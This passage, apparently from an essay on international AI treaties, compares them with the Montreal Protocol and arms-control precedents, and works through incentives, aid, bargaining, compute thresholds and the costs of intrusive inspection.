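| Its government can't control its own companies | Help with monitoring and inspections | Another signature |
| It gains by going ahead | Penalties, or benefits it would lose by cheating | Free safety tools that slow it down |
| It doesn't believe in the danger | Joint tests that it can repeat for itself | Cash without conditions |

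The Montreal Protocol used a trade ban to put pressure on countries that were unwilling to comply and a fund to help those that lacked the means. An AI agreement could do the same. Two kinds of help would suit developers that want to be careful but lack resources. Leading developers could share their safety tests, their filters against biological misuse and access to specialists, and governments could pay for secure data centres to protect smaller companies' models from theft.

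The threat of losing shared benefits can deter an unwilling party in the same way as a penalty. If a developer would gain 100 units by cheating and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the fine and the lost benefits must total more than 500 units to deter it. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, the total need only be more than 125 units. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the main benefit is the right to own large numbers of AI chips, which only members would have.

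Aid to a party that wants to be safe but lacks the means needs less checking than payment for restraint. The recipient of such aid will generally use it, as Somalia did with smallpox vaccine. A party paid for restraint has the same reason to cheat as one that faces a fine, so the donor has to inspect it just as closely.

Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to end. Under a United Nations scheme that let rich countries pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, some refrigerant factories earned so much by destroying a potent waste gas that they had a reason to produce more of it. Likewise, if governments paid reckless AI developers to slow down, others might behave recklessly to get paid. Rewards for safety should go to careful developers too, even though this costs more.

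Nordhaus also objects that any agreement may break down if countries can bargain over how to divide the gains. Suppose three countries share 300 units equally and any two can decide the division. Two could agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third could then offer one of them a better deal. He therefore prefers a single carbon price for all but the poorest countries. The Montreal Protocol's fund was less open to this problem because it paid the agreed cost of particular conversions. An AI fund could likewise pay for specific safeguards instead of giving each country a share of the profits.

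People whose work a treaty bans also need help. After the Cold War, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. Scher and colleagues suggest it as a model for AI researchers. By their estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so even generous salaries would cost little compared with a single large data centre.

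### The power to prevent every violation

If one violation could kill everyone, almost any intrusion seems justified. Bostrom took this reasoning to an extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI and human monitors watched for signs of a forbidden weapon. He didn't recommend building this system now, but thought it might be the only way to survive some vulnerabilities.

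Such power is itself dangerous, because officials who can see every computer could use that access against journalists or political opponents, and a government that controlled the inspectors could favour its own companies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could each veto any major decision, while other countries would have to accept the rules or lose their chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their treaty, but think having no treaty would be worse because control of superintelligence could then fall to between one and ten people. They propose to limit the danger by defining inspectors' powers narrowly and making several countries share them. They also point out that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that this has not led to tyranny.

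This answers someone who would otherwise let the race continue, but not someone who prefers a milder treaty. The nuclear comparison also holds only while dangerous AI needs a large, unusual building. Suppose a model takes 10,000 H100s about four months to train. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after six years 14 of those chips could do the same work in the same time. That is below the draft's limit of 16, so inspectors wouldn't be looking for them. Governments would then have to inspect much smaller computers or stop researchers from finding better methods, and either would intrude on far more people than inspecting data centres does.

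Mistakes become more common as the search widens. Suppose ten of 10,000 facilities are cheating, and a test catches 99 per cent of cheats but wrongly accuses 1 per cent of honest owners. It would identify about ten cheats and 100 honest owners, so about ten in eleven accusations would be false. That might be tolerable if each accusation led to a visit from an inspector, but it would be disastrous if it led to a missile strike.

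A climate treaty can avoid most intrusive surveillance because it doesn't need to catch every illegal tonne of emissions. An AI treaty may not need to catch every violation either. If risks are nearly independent, monitoring the few hundred largest computing clusters could remove much of the danger from new frontier systems without searching private homes. Any wider search should then be justified by how much more risk it would remove. Vaccines, software repairs and other defences would further reduce the need for surveillance, because people could survive some of the violations that inspectors missed.
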